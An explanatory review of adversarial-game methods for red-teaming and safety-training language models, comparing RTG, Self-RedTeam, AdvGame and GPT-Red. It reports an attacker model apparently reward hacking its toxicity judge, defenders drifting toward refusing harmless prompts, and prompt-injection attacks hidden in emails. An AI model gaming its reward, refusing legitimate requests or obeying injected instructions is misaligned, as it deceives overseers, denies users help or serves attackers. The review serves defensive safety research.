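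Reward hacking, in which a model trained to attack chatbots (a red model) earns high scores without causing any harm, is a real danger. One of the team's red models apparently did this. Its conversations with three chatbots all revolved around political news, and the toxicity model rated the political headlines it requested as highly harmful.

Perspective API, which raised no alert, is an imperfect check because it is designed to detect abusive language and would probably miss politely worded instructions for a crime. But the toxicity model gave a score of 15 to a reply containing a harmless headline about a trade deal with China, so the average of +7.43 in the contest with the defender trained alone doesn't look like proof of serious harm.

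One of the three chatbots was a version of OpenChat, the model against which the GRTS attacker had its 56% success rate. Some of those successes may have been headlines or other harmless text. To find out how many, people would have to read a sample of the replies. They would also need to check replies to the attacker trained alone, because the attacker with the higher score could just be exploiting the toxicity model's mistakes more often. The defenders' results need checking too, since a harmful reply that the toxicity model misses counts as safe.

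Ma and colleagues argue in an appendix that some of these errors would remain even if the toxicity model reproduced its training data perfectly. People disagree about what is harmful, and one person's judgements can be inconsistent, so no single number can represent them all. Other errors come from noisy data, or from a model too limited to capture complicated preferences.

The researchers consider the problem especially bad in red-teaming, where reinforcement learning encourages models to explore an enormous range of possible sentences. As the two teams change, their text becomes less like the examples the toxicity model learned from, and its scores become less reliable. They still prefer a learned score to hand-written rules, which they found even easier to get around. They point out that Llama 2's developers reduced the drop in reliability by training in repeated stages, with human feedback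 on the newer models' answers. GRTS has no such step, so its toxicity model stays the same throughout training.

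## What has been done with the idea since?

Ma and colleagues posted the last version of their paper in July 2024, and a journal has apparently accepted it since then. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* lists it, under that version's title, as a 2026 article in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*. There seems to be no public code for GRTS and no independent replication of the experiments. The two closest later papers don't use GRTS as a baseline, so it is unclear how it compares with later methods.

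### Who took up the idea

Cheng and colleagues cite RTG in *Self-Playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) and object that such games need an outside judge. In their own game, one model tries to get the other to say a secret word, so a simple check of the text can determine the winner. Safety can rarely be checked this way, and most later safety games still rely on a judge.

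Mickel Liu, Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented Self-RedTeam in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, which cites RTG as theoretical groundwork for attacks over several turns. Anselm Paulus and colleagues at Meta presented AdvGame in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. They cite RTG only in a survey of attack methods, and describe their set-up as similar to Self-RedTeam's. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) name three works as most similar to theirs, apparently including RTG, and describe their advance over RTG as one of scale. These citations show that the researchers knew of RTG, but not that they based their designs on it.

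*MAGIC* (2026), *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) all set an attacker against a defender, but they may have done so independently of RTG, since the idea is much older. *Learning to Attack and Defend* compares its design to generative adversarial networks, a 2014 method in which one network produces fake data and another tries to spot it.

The main designs differ from RTG in several ways:

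| Design | Models | Opponents during training | Zero-sum? | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTG | Separate attackers and defenders | Populations on both sides | Yes | Learned toxicity score |
| Self-RedTeam | One model in both roles | Current version only | Yes, apart from some added terms | Classifier that labels harm and refusal |
| AdvGame | One attacker, one defender | Running average of recent versions | No | Language model that compares two replies |
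| GPT-Red | One attacker, many defenders | Population of defenders | Often not | Automatic checks and language-model judges |

### Making refusal costly

Under RTG's payoff rule, a blue team could score very well by refusing everything. Self-RedTeam addresses this by making half of the starting prompts harmless. The attacker disguises the harmful prompts and rewrites the harmless ones to look suspicious. A classifier then judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.

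If harm and refusal each count for one point, the defender's score works out as follows, and the attacker gets the opposite:

| Reply | To a harmful prompt | To a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +2 | 0 |
| Safe answer | 0 | +2 |
| Harmful answer | −2 | 0 |

A defender that refuses everything averages 1 on an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, while one that tells them apart averages 2. Oddly, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt scores no lower than a refusal. Giving harm more weight than refusal would fix this.

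Paulus and colleagues object that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's job too easy. If the attacker gets the negative of the defender's reward, it wins whenever it confuses the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. In AdvGame, the attacker therefore scores only when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Gibberish earns neither side any reward. However, the convergence results behind GRTS no longer apply, because fictitious play can cycle forever in games that are not zero-sum.

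*Learning to Attack and Defend* also rewards the defender for helpful replies to harmless prompts. GPT-Red's designers could do this more easily because they worked mainly on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. The defender gets a reward when it ignores those instructions and finishes the user's task, so it gets nothing for refusing. Some of these tasks also address Cheng's objection about judges, since a program can check whether the defender revealed a secret PIN.

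### A proof that the defender is safe

Natasha Jaques, one of Self-RedTeam's senior researchers, presented the game as a step towards a provably safe model (Jaques (2025), in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*). She was referring to a theorem that the defender answers every possible prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium.

The proof uses the idealised game, in which an unsafe reply scores −1 for the defender and a safe one scores at least 0. Suppose the defender answers some prompt unsafely at equilibrium. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender averages −1. But the defender would get at least 0 by refusing everything, so it could gain by switching, which means this was not an equilibrium.

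The argument also holds for a one-round version of RTG if a stock refusal always counts as safe. It fails for three rounds because very safe replies can offset a harmful one, so the attacker may have no reason to choose the conversation with the harmful reply.

The theorem is stronger than Liu and colleagues claim, because it also holds for an ε-approximate equilibrium if ε is below 0.5. At such an equilibrium, one unsafe reply would mean that the defender's average payoff is at most −1 + ε. But the defender can always refuse, so its average payoff must also be at least −ε, and both can be true only if ε is at least 0.5. Showing that ε is below 0.5 is hard, though, because somebody would have to prove that no prompt gets an unsafe reply, which is the problem that red-teaming was supposed to solve.

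The proof also treats the defender's reply to each prompt as fixed, whereas chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. With random replies, the theorem covers only the average score for each prompt. A defender could average 0 on a harmless prompt by answering it perfectly half the time, for a score of 1, and harmfully the other half. "Safe" always means safe according to the reward model.

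The theorem also differs from the actual training, which adds rewards for correct formatting and for keeping the intent of the original prompt. Liu's team treat these as limits on which policies are allowed. For example, the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse them. They write that the theorem then applies "verbatim", but its proof relies on an attacker that always sends the same prompt and a defender that refuses everything, and the limits forbid both. The proof looks easy to repair by letting the attacker change its prompts for just one starting prompt and assuming that every prompt has at least one permitted safe reply.

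Even a correct theorem of this kind would guarantee safety but not usefulness. Suppose a refusal, which scores 0, is the best possible reply to some request. Then an attacker that always sends this request and a defender that always refuses are in equilibrium. The defender would also refuse every harmless question, but this doesn't lower its score because the attacker never asks one.

*MAGIC* therefore uses a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium. The defender must give its best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker would never choose, and the attacker chooses its prompt with those replies in mind. Always refusing doesn't qualify if even one harmless question has an answer worth more than 0. This better describes what a developer wants, but the training data for unchosen prompts is still missing, because the defender learns only from the prompts it receives.

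Paulus and colleagues derive a unique equilibrium for AdvGame. Both models are penalized for moving away from their starting points, so each prompt has exactly one best distribution of replies. However, the derivation assumes that the defender is told whether the original prompt was harmful, when it actually receives only the attacker's rewritten version. If the same wording can come from a harmful or a harmless original, the best reply depends on how often the attacker uses it for each, much as the guesser's best choice in the coin game depends on how often the hider uses her left hand.

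### One model on both sides

Self-RedTeam uses the same weights for both roles and gives each role different instructions. This saves memory, but La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that such training collapses into self-consistency, with the model agreeing with itself instead of testing itself. According to a summary by the news site NeuronFeed, they also argue that the training can reach an equilibrium in which the model always refuses, and they tested their ideas on Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They propose freezing the original model and training two small sets of extra weights, called adapters, one for each role.

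Paulus and colleagues similarly worried that a model that learns to be safe may refuse to write attacks. They also thought that a model that can write good attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They ran into the first problem when the standard Llama model would not write attacks, so they used a version without its safety training as the attacker.

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measures the conflict directly. When one model played both roles, the average similarity between the attacker's and the defender's updates was −0.0083, where −1 would presumably mean exactly opposite directions. With separate adapters it was −0.0001, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the conflict is real, but on average the two updates are nearly independent. The conflict might still add up over a long training run, though this measurement alone can't explain a collapse.

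Liu and colleagues do not respond to the critique in the version of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. Some of their results count against the critique. Their attacker became more varied during training, and the Qwen defenders kept answering nearly all harmless prompts. They also found it critical to scale the rewards for each role separately, which suggests that sharing weights causes manageable difficulties.

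Other results fit the critique better. In a variant without the private reasoning that normally precedes each message, a Llama defender answered only 53% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious. The reward for answering harmless prompts evidently wasn't enough to overcome a strong tendency to refuse. The full method, which includes that reasoning and extra training on ordinary answers, raised the figure to 94%.

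RTG trains separate models for its two sides, so the argument about shared weights doesn't apply to it. The argument about always refusing still applies, because that equilibrium comes from the payoffs, and RTG's payoffs protect against it even less than Self-RedTeam's do. Using separate models also doesn't guarantee real opposition, because both of RTG's teams started from the same small language model and the attacker may overlook the same weaknesses as the defender.

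### Does it help if the attacker learns?

Self-RedTeam made every model tested safer. On disguised harmful prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 37% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 68% to 21% for Llama-3.1-8B. The abstract reports a reduction of up to 95%, which seems to come from a much easier test with undisguised requests, where Llama's rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

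A fairer comparison is with a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks and given the same extra training on ordinary answers. For Qwen2.5-14B, that defender failed on 51% of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 37% for Self-RedTeam. On another collection, DAN, both failed on about 10%.

Liu's team were more careful than Ma's about the judge. For some tests they used judges that had supplied no rewards during training, and attack success rates still fell, for example from 22% to 11% for Qwen2.5-14B against one automated method. The gains were smaller against attacks spread over several turns, which are RTG's main subject. Such attacks still succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B for 40 of the 50 test behaviours (80%), down from 44 (88%). Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, so this result gives some support to Ma's insistence on longer conversations. *Learning to Attack and Defend* also includes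 longer conversations, training its attacker first on single prompts and then over several turns.

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame against Self-RedTeam. They also trained a version of AdvGame whose attacker learned to write in the right format but not to attack better. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame, attacker not improving | AdvGame |
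|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 15.0 | 10.3 |

The learning attacker helps, and on WildJailbreak it halves the remaining failures. But most of the improvement comes without it, which suggests that the contest itself is not the main source of the gain.

Two more routine design choices had larger effects. When the judge scored replies one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs, the WildJailbreak rate rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. When the models generated training text with their latest weights instead of a running average of recent ones, it rose to 49.5%. RTG also scores replies one at a time, so a better judge might have improved it more than a better solver. The running average loosely resembles fictitious play, but it blends the weights of one model and keeps no older opponents.

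AdvGame's results on Llama are worse. The trained defender answered only 70% of the harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak prompts, down from 99% for the original model. On the same test, Paulus's team measured 73% for a Llama model they had trained with Self-RedTeam's public code, whereas Liu's team had reported 94% for Self-RedTeam. The two teams used different judges, and methods often score lower when a competing team reruns them as baselines, so neither figure settles how often Self-RedTeam refuses such prompts.

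Wallace and colleagues found a clearer benefit from a learning attacker. In controlled prompt-injection experiments, defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster and became more robust than those trained against a frozen one, even when the frozen attacker could try out its attacks first. AdvGame's fixed attacker may have been good enough for a seven-billion-parameter model, while OpenAI's stronger defenders needed an opponent that kept improving.

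### Populations without a solver

Ma and colleagues argued that a large population was necessary for varied attacks. Self-RedTeam has no population, but its attacks still became more varied. By one classification, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's. A single opponent that keeps changing can apparently prevent much of this loss of variety.

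At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues first trained an attacker against one learning defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They got more variety by adding many defenders with different strengths. In one demonstration with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. This is the best evidence so far for RTG's use of populations, although it supports a population of defenders, while Ma's diversity bonus went to the attackers.

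The same experiments give some evidence on whether strategies beat each other in circles. On one task, Wallace's team tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers were almost always better against all the defenders, old and new. If circles were important there, some later attackers should have done worse than earlier ones against older defenders. At least on that task, overall skill seems to have mattered more than style, and the newest attacker could replace the earlier ones.

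OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in scenarios from a public competition, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. Training GPT-Red alone used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production models, so populations are practical at a far larger scale than RTG's.

The meta-game solver has been less influential. GPT-Red's training procedure picks a defender for each exercise, but does not fill in a payoff table or compute equilibrium probabilities. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame have no population to choose from. Liu and colleagues mention a 2025 project by Wang and colleagues that also used population-based training against prompt injections, but no later project seems to have combined populations on both sides with a solver, as GRTS does.
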